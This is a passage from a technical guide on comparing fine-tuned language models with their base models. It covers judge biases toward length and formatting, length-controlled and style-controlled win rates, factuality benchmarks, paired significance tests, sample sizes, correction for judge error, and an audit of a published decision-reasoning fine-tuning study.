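AlpacaEval's regression still returns a length-controlled win rate when few pairs have answers of equal length. Because it weakly penalizes large length coefficients, it will tend to attribute little of the preference to length and return a figure close to the raw win rate. A reader could easily take the small adjustment as evidence that length made no difference. Evaluators should therefore report the number of equal-length pairs alongside any length-controlled figure. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs are equal in length, the estimate depends mostly on the regression formula.

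The penalty is instead meant to stop developers from gaming the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. With the penalty it was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A fine-tuned model can inflate its score in the same way by accident if it gives short answers mainly when it doesn't know much.

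One simpler adjustment, the length-balanced win rate, averages with equal weight the win rate on pairs where the model's answer is longer and the win rate on pairs where it is shorter. In the example of 1,000 questions this gives 53.6%, almost the same as the regression. But it needs enough pairs in both groups, and the trick with shortened answers raised it by 40.8 points.

Even with plenty of pairs at every length, a length-controlled win rate measures something different from the raw one. The raw rate measures which answers the judge prefers as written, while the length-controlled rate estimates which the judge would prefer if the fine-tune's answers were as long as the base model's. Suppose a user asks how to store leftover rice. The base model says to refrigerate it, and the fine-tune adds that it should go in quickly because some bacteria survive cooking. A judge who prefers the second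 answer for its extra advice has a good reason, but across many such questions the regression would attribute part of that preference to length and remove it, just as it would if the extra advice were false.

### Adding format, order and the judge

Chatbot Arena's style control extends the same idea to formatting. It adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry regression that turns votes into model scores. Each feature has one coefficient shared by all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. Sharing coefficients helps when a fine-tuned model's answers are always longer than its opponents', because the effect of length can be estimated from votes between other models. This works only if voters react to length in the fine-tuned model's answers as they do in other models' answers.

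Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for the order of the answers and for the judge. Their basic formula for judge *r* is

P(A beats B) = logistic( θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A,r − λ_B,r )

where γ is the advantage of being shown first and λ is the judge's affinity for a model, which covers self-preference. In their analysis of MT-Bench they also include length and let the order effect differ between judges.

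| Effect on MT-Bench | Estimate | Win rate it gives between otherwise equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Being shown first | −0.165 | 46% |
| Being one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | 54% |
| Coming from the judge's model family | +0.411 | 60% |

The affinity estimate looks the largest but is the least certain. Katoch and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also report that models from the judge's provider moved up the most after correction, although removing a bias in their favour should by itself move them down. The interval for the order effect includes zero as printed, but the upper end is probably missing a minus sign. Correcting for all the effects changed the order of about one pair of models in ten.

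Some of these terms don't help when there are only two models. Random order lets the evaluator estimate the order effect, and natural variation in length may do the same for the length effect. But if a single judge always favors the fine-tune's family, no regression can distinguish that preference from quality, because both are present in every comparison. To separate them, the evaluator needs several judges and has to assume that at least one is neutral.

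With several judges, it makes sense to give each its own length coefficient. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, does this and assumes the coefficients come from a common distribution, which makes the estimates more stable for judges with few votes. It then checks whether including length improves the statistical model's predictions. If one judge gives the fine-tune a 65% win rate and another gives it 54%, and only the first has a large length coefficient, length probably explains much of the gap. The paper demonstrates the method only on simulated data.

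Katoch and colleagues write that correcting for known biases is "necessary but not sufficient", because nobody has yet checked at scale whether the corrected scores track the quality they are meant to measure.

### Changing the style but not the facts

Editing answers tests the effect of style more directly than regression, which infers it from answers that also differ in other ways. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took the Arena-Hard answers of one fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and made several versions of the set, each with one kind of change applied to every answer. GPT-4o mini then judged each version against the same opponent. For changes of style, the instructions were to keep every factual claim.

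| Change to every answer | Relative fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no synonyms | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

At these rates, a 50% win rate would fall to 43.5% if every answer contained an important error, and to 18.5% if the answers were compressed but kept their facts intact. The changes differ in size, since the sarcastic version altered every sentence and the wrong version altered one fact. Extreme compression may also have removed some content despite the instructions. GPT-4o mini is a small model and may have missed many of the errors, so the 13% doesn't measure how heavily it penalizes the errors it detects.

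Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately from their overall preference. Across models, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence that style drove the overall score than the correlations suggest, because the same judge gave all the ratings at the same time, and a good overall impression could just as easily have raised the style rating.

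Their comparison of benchmarks has a similar weakness. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that use known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. But with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. The abstract's claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures such as world knowledge is stronger than these figures support.

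The most relevant results come from models that Feuer and colleagues tested before and after DPO. All are versions of Llama 3 8B, named here after their supervised fine-tuning data. The world knowledge score is average accuracy on tests with answer keys, with a margin of error of 0.5 points.

| Model | World knowledge, before and after DPO | Arena-Hard win rate, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
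| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3% → 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0% → 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2% → 13.8% |

Knowledge fell slightly in all three cases while the win rate against GPT-4 rose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the change in Magpie's win rate implies that the DPO version would beat its starting model about 76% of the time. DPO also improved that model's safety by 5 points, so factors other than style may have influenced the judge, but greater knowledge was not among them.

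### Testing the judge and its instructions

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs designed to separate length from quality. In 50 pairs, one answer was mostly a padded version of the other, averaging 178 words instead of 64 and adding no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that favors content would choose the complete answer over the cut one but would not prefer the padded one. A third set of 50 pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces headings and lists. Each judge saw these pairs in both orders.

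The preference scores below are the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
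| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognize a complete answer, but at least two also rewarded padding. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28, so the scores for GPT-4o, Claude and even Gemini Flash could be zero. (Soumik states at one point that every judge preferred the shorter version, which these results contradict.)

Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4o, clearly preferred Markdown. Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but the gap is large. The preference matters for correctness because it was strong on factual questions, where Claude chose Markdown in all 20 judgments. Claude had no preference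 on creative writing.

Soumik also compared nine ways of prompting the judges and combining their verdicts. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. But it moved GPT-4o's score for padding from −0.04 to +0.26. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge.

The method that agreed best with human votes on MT-Bench combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and an order swap. It raised Claude's agreement from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. It also increased every judge's preference for the longer answer in padded pairs, except Gemini Pro's. People often like long answers too, so choosing a judge's prompt by its agreement with human votes may select for the length bias the evaluator wants to remove.

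LLMBar is a better test for this purpose, because one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on it from 74% to 87%, while the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes the drop to the order swap, which turned correct verdicts into ties when the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. The benchmark counts those ties as errors, so the combined method would do less harm to a win rate that counts each tie as half a win.

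### Making the answers alike

Prompting the judge removes only part of the effect, so Soumik recommends giving the answers the same formatting before judging. An evaluator can also match the answers' length when the models write them, after they are written, or in training.

The simplest control is to prompt the base model to match the fine-tune's layout and approximate word count on each question. If the fine-tune still wins, it has an advantage that the base model can't reproduce when prompted. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also suggest prompting for shorter or longer answers to deal with the positivity problem. But a longer target may lead the base model to pad or invent, so the evaluator should also prompt the fine-tune to write at the base model's usual length. A win at both lengths is hard to explain by length. The evaluator has to measure the new answers each time, because models often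 miss a target.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead puts a length limit in the question. It argues that many questions have no obvious right length, so without a stated limit a judge has to guess how much the user wanted. It also shows that such limits are still needed with statistical adjustment, since changing only the length instructions given to one fine-tuned Llama model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. None of these papers used length instructions to compare a fine-tuned model with its own base model.

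Rewriting both answers into a common form separates their content from their style. In the Mount Everest example, the base model's answer might become "Water boils at about 70 °C on the summit" and the fine-tune's "Water boils at about 80 °C on the summit", followed by its remarks on air pressure and pasta. The layout can no longer influence the judge, and the disagreement about temperature is easy to see. The fine-tune's answer is still longer because it makes more claims. Cutting those claims would instead test whether the answers differ on the point the user asked about.

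A script can strip out headings and bold type without changing the words. Rewriting the prose takes a language model, which may drop a caveat or correct the 80 °C without flagging it. The evaluator should list the claims in each answer before and after rewriting, have someone who doesn't know which model wrote the answer compare the lists, and publish how many pairs failed the check. Rewriting reduced one judge's self-preference in the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, and the edits by Feuer and colleagues show how much it can change a score. Neither study measured whether judges chose the more accurate model more often after rewriting.

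The third control is another fine-tune that learns the style without the new content. The developer has the base model answer the training questions, rewrites those answers in the style of the real training data without adding facts, and trains a copy of the base model on them for the same number of steps. This style-only model's win rate over the base model estimates the effect of style. The real fine-tune's win rate over the style-only model estimates what the new content added, as long as the two models' answers are similar in length and layout.

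The closest experiment is by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who varied the training pairs while keeping the questions and the source of the preferred answers the same. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to Llama's own answers, so the preferred and rejected versions differed in little else. In the other, it wrote the preferred answers from scratch. With the same training method, the best checkpoint trained on the first dataset gained 7.7 points on the June version of MixEval-Hard, while the best trained on the second lost 1.7. Incidental differences between training answers can apparently determine whether a model gets better or worse. But both datasets contained GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style.

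## Scoring correctness and estimating uncertainty

Even after adjustment for length and layout, a win rate does not measure correctness. To compare the models on correctness, an evaluator has to score both sets of answers and estimate how much of any difference could be due to chance.

Evaluators should store the answers that the judge compared and score those for correctness, so that every vote can be matched with a record of which answers were right. Developers often report a win rate on open-ended requests next to accuracy on a separate benchmark, where the prompt may ask for only a letter or a number. A fine-tuned model can pick the right letter there and still make false statements in the long answers that judges liked. Asking the models the judged questions again isn't quite enough either, because a model that samples with some randomness may answer 70 °C in one run and 80 °C in the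 next.

### Answer keys and tests

The simplest method compares each answer with a key. A short program can do this for multiple-choice and numerical questions, but it first has to find the answer in the text. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many public benchmarks, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score lower than random guessing would. Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so a gain in accuracy may only mean that the program can now find them. The evaluator should count the answers the program can't find separately for each model and have a person check some of them.

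For code, the evaluator runs the program against a set of tests and usually counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. Incorrect programs can still pass if the tests are weak. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, correctness on the full set barely changed. The scoring tests should therefore include some that the developer never used in training.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes across many variants of one question. It also found questions with no single best answer, for example because two options were the same. Few evaluators can recheck 1,000 entries, but the difference in accuracy depends only on the discordant pairs, and there may be just 200 of those. The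 rechecker should not know which model gave which answer and should check every discordant pair, since rechecking only the questions that the fine-tune lost would favour the fine-tune. A wrong key can also hide a discordant pair by marking both answers wrong, so it helps to recheck a sample of the "both wrong" pairs in which the two answers differ.

### Short factual questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer with a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. However, "No comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. Independent checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though the checkers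 were probably wrong in some of these cases. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because recent models score too high for it to separate them well.

SimpleQA replaced it for many purposes. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly. Two people answered each question independently, and questions stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of them, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the set was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, some had two right answers, and for others reputable sources contradicted each other.

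Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems with the original set, which includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and has dates for a third of its answers. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and kept 1,000 difficult questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right. With search or other tools, models scored nearly 100%, so the set is only useful for comparing what two models know without looking anything up. Epoch AI still reports *SimpleQA Verified* results in 2026, though it suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions.

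Both versions use a language model to compare each answer with the key. This is much easier than judging two answers without a key, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with only two of the grades. But Haas and colleagues found that the grader was inconsistent on answers that included extra information, gave approximate numbers, hedged, or claimed that the information doesn't exist. They told the grader to consider only the part that answers the question, and wrote acceptable ranges into the key. For the boiling point of water at the summit of Everest, a key might read "70 °C (accept 68 to 72)". Fine-tunes often add detail or hedge more than their base models, so the grader's error rate may differ between the two. The evaluator should check a sample of grades for each model.

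### Wrong answers and declined answers

A model can fail to answer correctly by giving a wrong answer or by declining to answer. A wrong answer usually does more harm, but a single accuracy figure counts both the same, as two models from the original SimpleQA results show.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |

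The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It puts GPT-4o slightly ahead. Wei and colleagues point out that it rewards guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts, so a guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 35 would therefore gain on average by guessing whenever it had an 18% chance of being right.

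They suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. If the penalty is more than about 0.38 of the credit for a right answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than GPT-4o. The right penalty depends on the use, and should be higher for a medical assistant than for a pub quiz helper.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual recall, reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores declined ones. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The hallucination rate is the easiest to misread, because a model that declines every question scores a perfect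 0%. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed a model with about a billion parameters as having the lowest rate.

In the running example, the base model answered 620 of 1,000 questions correctly and the fine-tune 580. Suppose the base model gave 230 wrong answers and declined 150 questions, while the fine-tune gave 400 wrong answers and declined 20. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, but wrong answers rose by 74%.

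Since August 2026, Epoch AI has instructed models taking SimpleQA Verified that a guess carries no penalty. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. The instruction makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it would be a mistake in a comparison of the answers users get, because it would hide any change that fine-tuning made in how readily the model declines.

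### Checking long answers claim by claim

For long answers, the evaluator can split the text into claims and check each one, as Lin and colleagues did with FActScore in the FLAME experiments. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, drop claims that are irrelevant to the question, and search the web for evidence on the rest. VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it leaves out opinions and advice.

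A model can raise its percentage of true claims by saying little. The developers of SAFE therefore proposed a score called F1@K, where K is the chosen number of true claims that a full answer should contain. Recall is the number of true claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of claims that are true. In the earlier example about the causes of a war, which model scores higher depends on K.

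| Measure | Base model | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 | 24 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Share of claims that are true | 90% | 80% |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The counts of true and false claims should therefore appear next to any combined score, so readers can decide whether 15 more true claims are worth 5 more false ones.

The counts also depend on how the program splits the text. "Spain won on 14 July in Berlin" could be one claim or three, so the evaluator should use the same splitter for both models. Checkers also make mistakes, and it is hard to know how many. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for faults in the datasets that researchers use to test checkers. It had four language models label the examples and flagged those where any model disagreed with the human label. Some of the human labels were wrong, and some of the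 examples were ambiguous. A checker's published accuracy is therefore uncertain, and the evaluator should have a person verify a sample of claims from each model.

### Testing the difference in accuracy

In the running example, the fine-tune alone is right on 80 of the 1,000 questions and the base model alone on 120. Each question scores +1 if only the fine-tune is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (80 − 120)/1,000, or −4 percentage points, which is the fine-tune's accuracy minus the base model's.

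The variance of these scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 for the 200 discordant questions and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.0016 = 0.1984. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.41 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −6.8 to −1.2 points.

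An evaluator who treated 62% and 58% as results from two separate sets of questions would get an interval from −8.3 to +0.3 and might conclude that the models could be equally good. The paired interval is narrower because the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split of discordant pairs would be if the models were equally accurate. Each discordant question would then be like the toss of a fair coin. In 200 tosses the expected count is 100 for each side, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a count of 80 is 2.83 standard deviations too low. With B and C for the two discordant counts, the test statistic is the square of that distance:

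(B − C)² / (B + C) = (80 − 120)² / 200 = 8

A statistic this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 200 (p ≈ 0.005). The calculation does not use the 800 concordant questions.

Now suppose the evaluator had used only 100 questions, with 8 discordant pairs won by the fine-tune and 12 by the base model. The difference is still −4 points, but 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about half the time (p ≈ 0.50, calculated exactly because the counts are small). The 95% interval runs from about −12.7 to +4.7 points, so the result doesn't rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

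### How many questions to use

The required number of questions depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect and on how often the models differ. Let *d* be the true difference in accuracy and D the share of discordant pairs. When *d* is small, the standard error is about √(D/n) for *n* questions. The result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because a normally distributed estimate falls less than 0.84 standard errors short of the truth 80% of the time. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

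n = 7.84 · D / d²

| Discordant share D | Difference to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 490 |
| 20% | 4 points | 980 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,920 |
| 20% | 1 point | 15,680 |
| 40% | 4 points | 1,960 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many questions. The 1,000 questions in the running example are just enough to detect a 4-point change reliably. A pilot of about 100 questions gives a rough value for D, but it could easily be off by 8 points, so the evaluator should allow a margin.

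### Repeated answers and related questions

If the models sample with some randomness, part of the difference between them is due to chance. The evaluator can reduce its effect by collecting several answers per question and averaging within each question before comparing the models. In the running example, suppose that 0.12 of the variance of 0.20 comes from this randomness and 0.08 from lasting differences between questions. With five answers per question, the variance falls to 0.08 + 0.12/5 = 0.104, and the margin of error falls from 2.8 points to 2.0. More repeats cannot bring the margin below about 1.8 points, so it is usually better to add new questions.

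When each question is answered several times, the evaluator should use a paired t-test on the question averages, because McNemar's test requires one result per question. Treating five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 separate questions would give a margin of error of 1.2 points, which is far too small. For long answers, the unit is also the question, not the claim.

Related questions cause a similar problem. A model that has learned the founding date of one Colombian municipality has probably seen a list of such dates, so 119 questions about them carry much less information than 119 unrelated questions. If questions come in groups of equal size *m*, and paired scores within a group have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 passages, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 questions carry about as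 much information as 270 unrelated ones. The interval in the running example widens to between −9.3 and +1.3 points, so the loss is no longer significant.

A bootstrap can deal with this. The evaluator draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, stresses that the resampling must keep the two models' results on each question together.

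### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sometimes an evaluator can check only some of the answers and has a judge's verdicts for the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the evaluator can identify the discordant pairs without an answer key. Suppose the 200 discordant pairs in the running example all come from yes-or-no questions. Sensitivity is then the judge's chance of picking the fine-tune when the fine-tune is right (0.85), and specificity is its chance of picking the base model when the base model is right (0.55). The judge picks the fine-tune in 122 of the 200 pairs, or 61%.

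(0.61 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

This is the true share, since the fine-tune is right in 80 of the 200 pairs. If the judge can call a tie, the formula stays valid when each tie counts as half a pick everywhere, including when measuring sensitivity and specificity. For questions with many possible answers, the evaluator must also account for concordant pairs, as in the formula from the first section.

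Calibrating a judge against people's votes recovers their preferences, not correctness. If people preferred the fine-tune in 130 of these 200 pairs, the formula would return 65%. Recovering the 40% requires labels that record which answer is right.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that picks at random. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. The following table uses the paper's variance formula, with 200 judged pairs, a true share of 40%, and 100 calibration labels for each of the two rates.

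| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Observed share | 95% margin on the corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 42% | ±10 points |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 46% | ±24 points |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 48% | ±49 points |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 49% | ±99 points |

The judge in the running example also has a J of 0.40, and its corrected share would be 40%, plus or minus about 23 points. That corresponds to anything from a 13-point loss in accuracy to a 5-point gain. Judging more pairs would narrow the margin, but not below 16 points, because the uncertainty from the 200 calibration labels would remain. Checking 200 randomly chosen discordant pairs directly would give a margin of 7 points.

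The paper's analysis implies that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat using the same labels for direct checks only if both are above about 0.85. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to win, although GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons. A small team with a few hundred questions is usually better off checking the answers directly.

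### Where the calibration labels come from

Calibration rates from one pair of models can be badly wrong for another. If an evaluator took a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 from a published test of the judge, the formula would turn the observed 61% into 68%. The 4-point loss in accuracy would then look like a gain of about 7 points.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. Language models graded single answers as right or wrong. The reversal occurred in biology with Mistral Large as the judge, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

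| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one set of rates for both models made the error much larger than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

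PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on the answers that people have checked, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average score on all the answers and on the checked ones. Suppose 58% of the checked answers are right, the judge approves 66% of them and 69% of the full set, and the fraction is one half. The estimate is 58 + 0.5 × 3 = 59.5%. PPI++ sets the fraction to minimize the estimate's variance, so with a poor judge the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the checked answers. PPI++ was the only method to get the direction right in biology, though its interval missed the true value.

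The two papers recommend different methods because they address different failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that PPI-style estimates go wrong when the proportion of correct answers differs between the checked answers and the test set. Fiedler shows that the epidemiologists' formula goes wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. An evaluator can guard against both failures by drawing questions at random from the test set and checking both models' answers to them. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. But a small difference does not make it safe to use a shared correction. In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate and the values of J did not differ significantly, the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points under the same judge.

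### What to report

The table below reports the running example in full. The length-controlled win rate and the split between wrong and declined answers are invented, and the other figures are calculated from the counts. A report on real models should also give the tie rule, the number of tied votes, the number of answers sampled per question and the number of separate groups of questions. If there are several judges, the table should show the vote figures for each judge separately. If the answers are long, it should also include rows for true and false claims per answer.

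| Result | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune's win rate, all pairs | 68.2% | 65.3% to 71.1% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 59% | 55% to 63% |
| Fine-tune's win rate on concordant pairs | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| Base model: correct, wrong, declined | 62%, 23%, 15% | 59.0% to 65.0% correct |
| Fine-tune: correct, wrong, declined | 58%, 40%, 2% | 54.9% to 61.1% correct |
| Difference in accuracy | −4.0 points | −6.8 to −1.2 points |
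| Discordant pairs: only fine-tune right, only base model right | 80, 120 | McNemar's test: p ≈ 0.005 |
| Judge correct when only the fine-tune is right | 85% (68 of 80) | 77% to 93% |
| Judge correct when only the base model is right | 55% (66 of 120) | 46% to 64% |

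## Checking a published win rate

Most published claims come with far less information than that, typically a win rate, the name of the judge and perhaps a significance test. Jansen's paper on training models to make decisions is good practice because it reports both a win rate and a separate check of the fine-tuned models' calculations.

### The study

Jansen trained Qwen3.5 models of five sizes, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to reason by a method called Question–Option–Criteria (QOC). The model states the decision, lists the options and criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and scores every option on every criterion. It then adds up each option's weighted scores and recommends the option with the highest total. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes the same weighted sum and notes as one advantage that a user can see which criteria influenced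 the result most.

The training examples came from Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the five models. In the version that Jansen evaluated, the model does the QOC analysis in its reasoning and then writes a fuller answer explaining the recommendation. Jansen created 100 decision questions with background information, had the fine-tuned and untuned models answer them, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which answer was preferable. The figures below are out of 100.

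| Fine-tune | Questions with every calculation right | Wins over the untuned model of the same size | Wins over the untuned 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2 | 98 | 12 |
| 2B | 15 | 87 | 35 |
| 4B | 65 | 82 | 49 |
| 9B | 87 | 79 | 53 |
| 27B | 95 | 61 | 61 |

The smallest fine-tune got all its calculations right on only two questions, but the judge preferred it to the untuned 0.8B model 98 times. If both checks used the same answers, at least 96 of those wins came on questions where it had miscalculated. It also lost to the untuned 27B model 88 times, so its 98 wins probably reflect how weak the untuned 0.8B model was more than how good the fine-tune was.

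The abstract says the gains are particularly strong "once models are large enough" to do the calculations reliably. But in the same-size comparisons, the gain was largest where the calculations were worst. Jansen acknowledges in the results section that weaker base models gained most.

The last column rises with the number of correct calculations. But larger models are better at both calculating and writing, so this doesn't show that correct calculations won the votes. Comparing the 4B and 9B fine-tunes suggests that correct calculations mattered little. The 9B model calculated correctly on 22 more questions, yet the two did about equally well against the untuned 27B model (49 and 53 wins) and the untuned 9B model (81 and 79). A better test would compare a single fine-tune's win rate on the questions where it calculated correctly with its win rate on the rest. The 4B model would suit this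 well, with 65 questions in one group and 35 in the other.

### Correct sums and good recommendations

A model can do every sum correctly and still recommend the wrong option. Suppose a courier firm asks whether to buy an electric or a diesel van, and the model scores each van out of 10.

| Van | Running costs | Range | Purchase price | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
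|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Diesel | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Both sets of totals are correct, but the diesel van comes out ahead in the first and the electric van in the second. The scores can also be wrong. If the firm's longest route is only 80 km, a 4 may be the wrong score for the electric van's range, and checking the addition won't reveal that.

A wrong sum also does not always lead to a wrong recommendation. With the first set of weights, a model that miscalculated the electric van's total as 6.1 would still choose the diesel. The smallest fine-tune may therefore have made sensible recommendations on many of the 98 questions where it miscalculated.

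Jansen notes that the QOC format makes it possible to check whether the criteria are reasonable, but the published check covers only the calculations and whether the model chose the option with the highest total. The untuned models have no comparable score because they were not trained to write out these calculations. The check therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made the recommendations better or worse.

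### The audit, step by step

The table follows the order in which an evaluator makes the choices.

| Step | What the paper reports | What it does not report | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and prompt | Untuned Qwen3.5 models in five sizes | The prompt, the reasoning setting and the number of unfinished answers | Full settings, and a test of the untuned models with a QOC prompt |
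| Questions | 100 synthetic questions from several domains that suit QOC | How they differ from the training tasks | Questions from people who did not make the training data |
| Judge | One model from a different company | Its prompt, and whether it saw the reasoning | A second unrelated judge and a comparison with people |
| Order | Nothing | Which answer came first | Verdicts in both orders |
| Length | Nothing | The length and layout of the answers | Length distributions and a win rate at equal length |
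| Correctness | The fine-tunes' calculations | The accuracy of the facts and recommendations | An answer key where possible, and a blind fact-check elsewhere |
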